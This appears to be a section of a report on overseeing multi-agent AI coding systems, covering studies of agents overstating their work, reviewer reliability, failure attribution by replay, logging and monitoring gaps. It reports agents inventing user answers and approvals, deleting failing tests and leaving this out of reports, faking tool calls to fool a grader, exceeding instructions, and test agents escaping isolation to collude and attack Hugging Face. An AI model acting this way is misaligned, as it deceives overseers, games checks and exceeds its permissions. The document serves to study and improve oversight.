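- An *overstatement* is a claim that goes beyond the agent's evidence, whatever the cause.
- *Deliberate deception* is an attempt to create a false impression when the agent has information that shows it is false.

A transcript is usually enough to establish an overstatement, because a reader can compare the claim with the tool results. Establishing deception takes more evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent acknowledges that its claim is false, an attempt to delete a log, or the same claim repeated after a correction. In the migration, a subagent would be making an honest error if it deleted `test_refunds` because it wrongly concluded that the test covers a discontinued feature. If it reasons that the orchestrator will reject the work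 unless the test disappears, and then leaves the deletion out of its report, it is deceiving the orchestrator.

An agent's written reasoning can omit what led to its choice, so reasoning that looks innocent doesn't rule out deception. A developer could also run the same job many times and tell the subagent in half the runs that the orchestrator will compare the files. If the subagent discloses deletions far more often in those runs, it is less likely that it omitted them in the others because it didn't know about them, though the warning might simply make it more careful.

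Fabrication is especially hard to classify. In one case from Transluce, an agent had to interview its user with a question tool and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent claimed the user had made a specific choice, and it saved the invented decisions in the project. The agent had no answers to misread, so this was not an honest error in the usual sense. But the transcript doesn't establish that the agent knew it was inventing them.

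*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstate their work, without addressing intent. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files that fit within their contexts, then checked which files each agent had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the file sets large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work.

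Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models 1,200 more times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Agents with subagents completed more reviews. Among the reviews still incomplete, however, misleading reports became more common with the Claude models and stayed at or near 100 percent with the GPT models. The runs that remain incomplete with subagents may be the hardest, so this doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes models less honest. Orchestrators may also simply pass on what they receive. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

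### Transluce's study of 8,600 sessions

Transluce measured how often agents mislead their users in ordinary work, using sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's coding. It looked for *overselling*, which means giving a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a review or check without the user's permission. Transluce classed a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

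A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript by a detailed set of rules. The researchers developed the rules in several steps:

1. They gave Claude Fable a description of the behaviour and annotated transcripts. The model drafted the rules, and the researchers reviewed and rewrote them.
2. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases marked severe and compared the results with a small set of transcripts that people had labelled.
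3. After several rounds of changes, they had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against each severe verdict and then decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed the rules again.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
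| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The severe cases include agents that claimed a review had passed before it finished, and others that invented a person's approval. Another agent declared a change ready to merge without starting the reviewing agents that its instructions required. One orchestrator saw that a subagent had failed, did the work itself despite instructions not to, and marked the job as a success. A false approval is worse than an ordinary overstatement because it can persuade a person to skip the check that would have caught the mistake.

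The judge's severe verdicts are probably more reliable than its overall figure of 34.7 percent, which includes borderline cases, such as an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the menu. Transluce designed the checks mainly to remove false alarms from the severe category, so the true severe rate may be higher, especially since omissions are hard to spot in a long transcript. The overall figure is close to the 37 percent that Yang, He and colleagues found, but both studies used SWE-chat, and one counted sessions while the other counted reports.

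The difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own could come from the users, their tasks or their instructions. One SWE-chat user accounts for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that person's projects had explicit rules about review that an agent could evade.

Comparisons between models are unreliable for a similar reason. The judge found overselling in 62.2 percent of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, but developers use different models for different tasks. Suppose two models both oversell in 10 percent of small jobs and 50 percent of large ones. If small jobs make up 80 percent of the first model's work and 20 percent of the second's, their overall rates are 18 and 42 percent, although they behave identically. The Opus 4.7 figure also comes from only 46 sessions, which gives a 95 percent confidence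 interval of roughly 9 to 31 percent. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks, as Transluce recommends.

### Believing a false report and rejecting a true one

An orchestrator that accepts a false report builds on broken work, but one that rejects a true report wastes time redoing good work. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports are false, and the orchestrator has a subagent redo any job whose report looks suspicious. If it rejects 8 of the false reports and 18 of the 90 true ones, it rejects 26 in total, most of them true. Redoing the 18 good jobs at twelve minutes each takes more than three and a half hours of subagents' time.

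Agents' claims of success need more checking than their admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined coding agents' final reports on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to have completed the work. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

Anthropic tested whether models notice an unreliable source. In each episode, a listener that couldn't observe its world made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

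Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on one route moves at 40 km/h and the liar reports 70. The average is 50, so a listener that trusts everyone would prefer this route to another where traffic moves at 45. A listener that ignores the liar would get an average of 40 and choose correctly.

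As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

The liar could be detected because the reports overlapped. In the migration, the four subagents work on different files, so their reports can all sound plausible and not contradict one another even if one is false. The orchestrator would have to create overlap, for instance by running one group's tests itself.

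Anthropic points out that general scepticism would not solve the problem. More scepticism would have hurt the groups in its "hidden profile" tasks, which had to believe facts that only one agent knew. Scepticism can also be misplaced, as when one of Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators rejected a correct date because of a mistaken memory. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, which suggests that a model can get better at telling good reports from bad ones without becoming more sceptical overall.

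### When another instance reviews the work

An orchestrator can ask a new instance of the same model to review a subagent's work. This helps if the model can recognise the subagent's mistakes on a second look. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft and wrote a final version but couldn't run the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
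| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably by reviewing them, but Opus 4.7's drafts did not improve when it reviewed them itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's drafts, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13 that had worked.

Mistakes that the agent's own tests missed are much harder to find. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took code that agents had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests, and paired it with correct code by the same model for the same request. Ten models judged each version separately and were right 53 percent of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Choosing a stricter reviewer therefore mostly replaced wrongly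 accepted code with wrongly rejected code.

Other measurements vary widely with the kind of defect. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 changes that had introduced known bugs into Python projects. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 changes with security flaws, from projects such as Firefox. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared agents' reviews of instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, with concerns that people had raised about the same files.

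| Study | What the reviewers had to find | Share they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira and colleagues | Known bugs | About 33% for the best systems, 8.1% for Google's Gemini Code Assist |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | Security flaws | 32.5% to 78.1%, depending on the model |
| *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* | People's concerns about instruction files | 1.3% to 3.9% |

A reviewer can make useful comments and still miss the important bug. Pereira and colleagues rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, even though it found few of the known bugs. Most of the other systems in that study used models that are now fairly old, and they read each change without a full coding agent's tools. The security study used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In 68 percent of these models' misses, the reviewer raised a problem in the right file but gave the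 wrong explanation, so an orchestrator that checked only which files the reviewer flagged would count many misses as successes.

Combined reviewers can still miss flaws, even when they run on different models. If the eight models in the security study had missed flaws independently, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 0.02 percent, and together they would probably have found all 265. Instead, all eight missed the same 23. Some flaws are apparently hard for every current model to find, and two instances of the same model are likely to miss even more of the same flaws.

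When adding a second model to a review catches more errors, it is hard to tell whether that is because the model is different or because it is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review each by Opus and GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Reviewing in a fresh session instead of the original one made no significant difference either. This was a small study by one author, who excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

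*The End of Code Review* (2026) nevertheless argues that agents can take over code review from people. It recommends that several independent agents review each change and that all of them must approve it, but acknowledges that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to create. Requiring unanimous approval would still have left those 23 security flaws undiagnosed.

Reviewers also need to know what the code is for. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. In the migration, a reviewer could approve consistent code that writes the month first if the orchestrator doesn't supply the user's rule about dates.

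### Checking files, exit codes and differences

The orchestrator or the scaffold can check the second subagent's claim about its tests without asking a model for an opinion. Here, `before` and `after` are labels for the versions of the project on either side of the subagent's work:

```
git diff --stat before after -- tests/   # list the test files that changed
git checkout before -- tests/            # restore the original tests
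pytest tests/ ; echo $?                  # run them and print the exit code
```

The first command shows that the subagent removed lines from a test file. The second restores `test_refunds`, which then fails, so the third prints 1 instead of 0. Restoring the old tests also undoes any legitimate changes to them, such as replacing a call to the old library, so if a restored test fails, the orchestrator has to read the diff to find out why.

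A list of changed files doesn't show that the changes work, and an exit code of 0 shows only that one program finished without reporting an error. It may even be the wrong program. For example, if an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to print only the last five lines of output, the exit code comes by default from `tail`, which returns 0 even if every test failed.

Tests can also leave out what the user wanted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecBench* that agents now write more code than developers can review, which leaves tests as the main check. An agent can then learn to pass the tests without meeting the user's goal. *SpecBench* therefore uses a second, hidden set of tests that combine features the visible tests check separately. Tests that an agent writes for itself are even weaker. Cuadron and Gupta found that they barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake. In the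 migration, the best tests would be ones written before the work started, which the subagents would not have permission to edit.

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much an outside check helps. Ten agents worked through sequences of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents completed 51 percent of the sequences on their own, and 59 percent when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. An imperfect check still helped, since wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points.

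A model may be better at checking a report against a transcript than at finding bugs in finished code. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a subagent's report into claims and searches the subagent's transcript for evidence for each one. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent when the same model was simply asked to find them, and raised fewer false alarms. Searching the transcript uses many more tokens than comparing files or checking an exit code.

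Agents can also forge records. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The scaffold should therefore run the important checks itself and store the results where no instance can edit them.

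## Working out which instance caused a failure

A failed check shows that a job went wrong, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know where. *Failure attribution* means identifying the instance and the step that caused a run to fail. Finding a mistake isn't enough to identify the cause, because most of the successful debates Pitre and colleagues examined contained mistakes too.

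The usual test looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) states it formally. For each step t of a failed run, keep everything before t, replace the action at t with the ideal one, and let the agents carry on from there. K is the set of steps for which the new run succeeds. Then

decisive step = the smallest t in K

and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

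### Earliest cause, last chance and responsibility

Suppose the database migration ends with the month first in `billing.py`, although a reviewing instance had looked at the file:

| Step | Instance | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Orchestrator | Writes the second subagent's brief without the date rule |
| 40 | Second subagent | Converts `billing.py` using the new library's default, month first |
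| 95 | Reviewer | Has instructions to check the date format, but approves the file |
| 97 | Orchestrator | Merges the work without comparing old and new dates |

Correcting any of these four steps would have saved the run, so the usual test traces the failure to the earliest one, the orchestrator's brief at step 9. The subagent followed that brief faithfully. But the last chance to prevent the failure was step 97, and the responsible party was the reviewer at step 95, the only instance explicitly told to check the dates.

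Researchers disagree about which step to label. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, the paper treats the error as recoverable until that agent misses it, so it would probably choose step 95. The annotation rules in *SearchAuditor* (2026) point to step 9, because they define the decisive step as the one that set the run on the wrong path, even if a later step could have rescued it.

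A model that looks for one kind of cause will score badly against labels for another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on failed airline tasks where the label marked where the agent gave up, usually near the end. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step 6 times. When the researchers explained the labelling rule to another model, its accuracy roughly doubled, but always choosing the last step was still more accurate.

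People also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labeled 289 runs and chose different steps in up to about 60 percent of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as searching the web first or writing code first. The paper therefore keeps every expert's answer and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. A developer can use such a list directly. In the migration, adding the date rule to the brief and giving the reviewer a test for dates are both worthwhile, whichever step is blamed.

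### When two errors combine

The usual test assumes that correcting one step is enough. If the first subagent breaks `orders.py` and the third breaks `refunds.py`, and either fault alone makes the tests fail, they will still fail after one is corrected. K is then empty, and the usual test identifies no cause. A developer has to try correcting two steps together and accept a set of causes as the answer. *POIROT* (2026) records faults as sets of components. Its system has seven components, each either implicated or not, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible answers.

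Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together. For example, the first subagent changes `find_customer` to return an empty value, instead of an error, when no customer matches. The third subagent deletes a check for empty values because `find_customer` never used to return one. The service crashes only when both changes are present. Undoing either would prevent the crash, so the usual test identifies whichever subagent acted first as the cause, though that order may only reflect how fast each one worked.

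*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame instead, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages each error's effect over every order in which the errors could be added. Suppose replays fail 0 percent of the time with neither of two errors, 10 percent with only the first, 20 percent with only the second and 80 percent with both. The first error adds 10 percentage points on its own and 60 when the second is already present, for an average of 35. The second adds 20 on its own and 70 when the first is already present, for an average of 45. The two shares add up to the 80-point increase. Ten suspect steps have 1,024 combinations, so in practice the method has to sample them. So far it has been validated only on synthetic examples.

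### Tracing a failure back through the run

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out a faulty test or environment before blaming an instance. For example, the second subagent's brief may lack the date rule because the scaffold cut off the end, not because an instance left it out. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that decides whether an agent or a defect in the task caused a failure. Its best version, which could run code while investigating, agreed with human labels at κ = 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

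The investigation of the migration could then go as follows:

1. Rebuild the tree of calls, from the orchestrator to its subagents and any subagents of theirs.
2. Use the version history to find which instance last changed `billing.py`, and read that instance's brief.
3. Put the relevant events from all the transcripts in order.
4. Choose a step that may have caused the failure, and replay the run from there with one change.
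5. Replay it from the same step without the change, and compare the results.

The third task is difficult because parallel transcripts don't share step numbers. Suppose the first subagent's transcript records saving `dates.py` at 10:14:03, and the second's records reading it at 10:14:05. If their machines' clocks differ by three seconds, the second subagent may have read the old version. Recording the file's version number with both events would show which version it read. Messages also establish part of the order, since a subagent can't read a brief before the orchestrator writes it.

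The benchmarks by Chen and colleagues and by In and colleagues don't test this skill, because only one agent acts at a time in their runs. Their results may therefore be too optimistic for a job with four subagents working in parallel.

### Replaying a run with one change

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test how well 13 current models diagnose failures. They collected 62 failed runs by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a whole run, then named a step and a replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to its state just before that step, executed the replacement and let the original agent finish the job five times. They also did five replays with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is

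(success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try anyway. When Canale and Soulis replayed the failed runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7 percent of the replays succeeded.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. These are three of the proposed repairs:

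| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The change based on the third diagnosis made things worse. The change based on the second looks helpful, but five replays are too few to be sure. If it had no effect and three of the ten replays happened to succeed, all three would be in the same group of five about one time in six. A repair that works also doesn't prove that the diagnosis found the earliest cause, because a good email at step 43 might make up for something the agent overlooked earlier.

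Across all 62 runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. There were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if the score had measured agreement with the step that most other models chose. Agreement with a label can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a diagnosis will help fix a failure.

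### Why replays can mislead

Because models choose their actions partly at random, one successful replay is weak evidence of what caused a failure, and replaying a long job many times takes a lot of compute. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the noise in comparing two versions of a run by starting both from the same snapshot and using the same later random draws for both.

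*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the history fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision and samples only that decision. It avoids full reruns because their later parts may diverge for unrelated reasons. In the migration, a developer could sample the orchestrator's next action 50 times with the user's instruction about `billing.py` in the compaction summary and 50 times without it. This takes little compute and changes no files, but it can't show whether a later step would have caught the mistake.

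The restored state may also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, not a model, chose the actions. Replays from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

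The snapshots left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 replays matched the original. The omission never changed whether the task succeeded, so its effect on real agents is unknown. But the experiment shows that a developer should compare an unchanged replay with the original run, because two replays can share the same fault.

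Outside services also complicate replay, because a web page may have changed or a company may have retired the model since the original run. The scaffold can reuse the responses it recorded in that run, but it has none for calls that only the corrected agent makes. It also has to block or simulate actions such as sending email.

Even with a perfect snapshot, the result of a replay depends on what is restored. If a false note led an instance to damage files, correcting the note in the instance's context doesn't repair the files. To measure the note's full effect, the replay has to start before the instance acted on it.

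### Automatic attribution since 2025

Who&When, published in 2025 with 184 failed runs, was the first benchmark for failure attribution in systems with several agents. According to Chen and colleagues, models in its experiments identified the agent labelled as responsible 51 to 54 percent of the time, but the labelled step only 12.5 to 13.5 percent. Its logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the prompts and messages each agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures from such logs.

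For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues recorded both inputs and outputs in 220 failed runs. They then gave an investigating agent different amounts of information:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The investigating agent also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, accuracy with replay fell to 60.6 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 27.6 percent for identifying the step. In and colleagues argue that such low scores come partly from accepting only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen.

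Much higher figures come from runs in which researchers planted the error. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then injected errors, producing 12,326 failed runs. It kept only the injections that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so each labeled error was tested as the cause of its failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) had earlier made some of its labels the same way and others by correcting steps in runs that had failed naturally.

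*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on planted errors. Its simple ranking model compares the words and word fragments in each step and learns from labelled failures which steps tend to be at fault. The model found the exact step in 90.9 percent of the 6,257 text runs in *Who&When Pro*, but in only 27.1 percent of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

Part of that gap probably comes from traces that the injection leaves behind. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one subset of *Who&When Pro*, the agent writes no reasoning after the injected error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 percent of the time. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8 percent of the errors when they hid the content words, which suggests that the program relies heavily on the form of a step. On agent frameworks left out of its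 training, it found 49.0 percent of the errors overall, about the same as the 49.4 percent found by always choosing the last step.

A shortlist of steps may be more useful than a single answer. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the program ranked the labelled step first 37.5 percent of the time and in its top three 77.8 percent of the time. These runs average about nine steps, so three steps picked at random would include the labelled one about a third of the time. A developer could still save effort by replaying the top three first. A model that reads the transcript can also help narrow the search, because *VERSE* (2026) found that reading identifies the kind of fault far more reliably than its location.

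### What a log has to record

The scaffold could store a record like this for the second subagent in the migration:

```
instance:     sub-2
parent:       orchestrator, call 14
model:        example-model-5, build 2026-11-03
brief:        full text in briefs/sub-2.txt
permissions:  edit files 31-60; run tests; no web access
transcript:   every input, output and tool result, with times
call 57:      ran convert_dates.py (copy saved), exit code 0
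  read:       dates.py, version 7
  changed:    billing.py, version 3 -> version 4
```

The instance and parent identifiers let a developer rebuild the tree of calls. The brief shows whether the subagent ignored the date rule or never received it. The permissions help establish which instance was responsible, because one that couldn't edit `dates.py` couldn't have repaired it. Replaying the failure requires the exact model the instance used, since a newer one might not make the same mistake. The log also needs a copy of any script the instance ran, because one call to a script can change a hundred files. File versions show what the subagent read and help put events from different transcripts in order.

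TraceElephant's records contain most of this information. They include each agent's configuration and tools, its complete input and output at every step, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. The listed fields don't include each instance's parent or each file's version, which matter more when subagents work in parallel.

Existing tools record some of the items on the list. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, gives each operation an identifier, a parent, and start and end times, which is enough to rebuild the tree. A developer has to add details such as permissions and file versions. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so a developer who discovers the wrong dates six weeks later may have only the files and their Git history.

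When the log is incomplete, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends leaving the cause unresolved and stating which observation is missing. For the migration, the entry might read, "The second subagent's brief wasn't saved, so we can't tell whether it contained the date rule."

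## What an overseer can see when many instances work at once

Failure attribution starts from a failure that someone has already noticed. An *overseer*, the person or team responsible for what agents do, has to notice the harm in the first place, often while the agents are still working. Four things make this harder when several instances share a job:

- The user sees only the orchestrator's summary.
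- There are too many transcripts to read.
- Code has effects that no transcript shows.
- A harmful result may be visible only across transcripts.

Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. An overseer who opens the transcripts no longer depends on the summary but may have too much to read. Hiring more readers helps with the volume, but they still can't see what a script did after it printed "done". If each reads a different transcript, they may all miss harm that two instances caused together.

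### The summary and the transcripts behind it

Suppose each of the five transcripts in the database migration is 150,000 tokens long, and the user receives a closing message of 200 tokens. The subagents chose what to report, and the orchestrator chose what to repeat from their reports. The user can open the transcripts, but they total 750,000 tokens, or about 560,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 37 hours, though the subagents may have worked for twelve minutes.

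An overseer can use a model to review agents' interactions. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of them and flag those that departed from what the user wanted, according to AI News. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every workload in which models used tools. In the company's newer system, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computation.

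Reviewing transcripts in stages saves a lot of money. If the classifiers flag 1 percent of 10 million transcripts, the investigators have 100,000 to read. But the investigators never see what the classifiers miss, and a first stage that checks one instance at a time is likely to miss harm that depends on two instances.

### Effects outside the transcript

A script can change files that the transcript doesn't list. It can also start a program that keeps running after the subagent has finished, such as one that copies the database every night. The transcript may include the command that started the program, but it won't record the copying. To see these effects, the overseer needs records from the systems the agent acted on, such as file histories, database logs and network traffic.

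The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered from network traffic that some of its test agents were acting against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, three days after the harmful activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed 122 runs of the same cybersecurity challenge and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

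Outsiders can sometimes detect the combined effects of many agents without any transcripts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

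System records can have gaps too. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting, so some events never reached customers' audit logs. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and no alarm was set to go off if the number of log entries dropped. OpenAI learned of the gap in February 2026, when customers reported it. So an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in a log also needs to know that the log is complete.

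### A leak that neither transcript shows

Suppose the second subagent in the migration copies 5,000 customer records into the shared working folder so that its tests have realistic dates. Half an hour later, the orchestrator instructs the fourth subagent to put the project online so that the user's colleagues can read the documentation. The fourth subagent publishes the whole folder on the internet, including the customer records.

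Neither subagent intended any harm or knew what the other had done. One transcript shows an instance preparing test data, and the other shows an instance publishing a software project. The general argument is:

1. Each transcript contains only what one instance read and did.
2. Actions that are acceptable separately can cause harm together.
3. The overseer judges each transcript by itself.
4. So the overseer can approve every transcript and still miss the harm.

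The conclusion follows from the premises, but each of the premises has exceptions.

The first is weaker than it looks, because instances read shared state. If the fourth subagent lists the folder's contents before publishing it, `customers.csv` appears in its transcript, where both the subagent and the overseer can notice it. The orchestrator could require this listing in the brief. The listing won't help if the second subagent called the file `test_data_2.csv` and the fourth never opened it.

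The second premise may not hold if the company forbids copying customer records out of a database, because the second subagent's transcript alone would then show a violation. But such a rule would also flag a lot of harmless work. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 jobs copy customer records into a working folder and 40 publish the folder. If the two are independent, about 2 jobs do both, so the overseer has to investigate 50 jobs to find 2 leaks. That may be worth it for customer records, but no sensible rule would forbid either of the two changes to `find_customer` that crashed the service only in combination.

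The third premise is that the overseer reads the transcripts separately, but the overseer could choose to read them together. Reading them separately is reasonable if the instances are isolated, because they then can't affect one another. Subagents that share a folder are not isolated. Separate runs are supposed to be isolated, but in two incidents in July 2026 they were not.

### Reviewing the logs together

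The obvious reply to the argument is that the overseer can combine the logs. A log for the shared folder might contain these lines:

```
10:21  sub-2  wrote test_data_2.csv   (source: customer database)
10:48  sub-4  published the folder    (public web address)
```

An overseer who reads the two lines together can see the leak, but finding them among everything else is difficult. Comparing every pair of transcripts takes 10 comparisons for five instances and 719,400 for 1,200. Harm that needs three instances is even harder to find this way, because 1,200 transcripts form about 287 million groups of three. Sorting events by the file or folder they affect avoids these comparisons, but it requires logs that record what scripts changed and where data came from.

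Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to catch this kind of harm. If an overseer reads 100 of 1,000 transcripts, the sample has a 10 percent chance of including the transcript of the subagent that copied the records, but only a 1 percent chance of including both subagents' transcripts.

A joint review by a model is cheap for a single job. Reading all five of the migration's transcripts once would cost less than $4 at a guessed price of $5 per million tokens. Timing is a bigger problem than cost, because a review after the job would find the leak only once the records were public. The scaffold could instead scan any folder for customer data before publishing it. This scan needs no transcripts and would have prevented the leak, but it covers only a kind of harm that someone anticipated.

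### Test runs that were supposed to be isolated

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came from separate runs of a cybersecurity test and were not subagents of one orchestrator. OpenAI meant to keep the runs isolated from one another. In each run, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, 2026. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

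The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all installed software from one server, which did not keep their activity separate. The agents noticed traces of each other there and began to leave messages, which required only the permissions an agent needs to install software.

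A warning had come on July 4, when the combined activity of many agents overloaded the server and caused an outage. The outage led to a security investigation. OpenAI says it fixed a weakness that had given agents administrator access, then switched to a new copy of the server, which erased the earlier messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were sending messages again because they still shared a server.

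The incident is only partly an example of harm that no single transcript shows. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, and METR reports that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Almost any participant's transcript would therefore have alarmed a careful reader. METR says only that there were tens of thousands of agents, but if there were 20,000, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one attacker. In this respect, the difficulty was reading enough transcripts in time.

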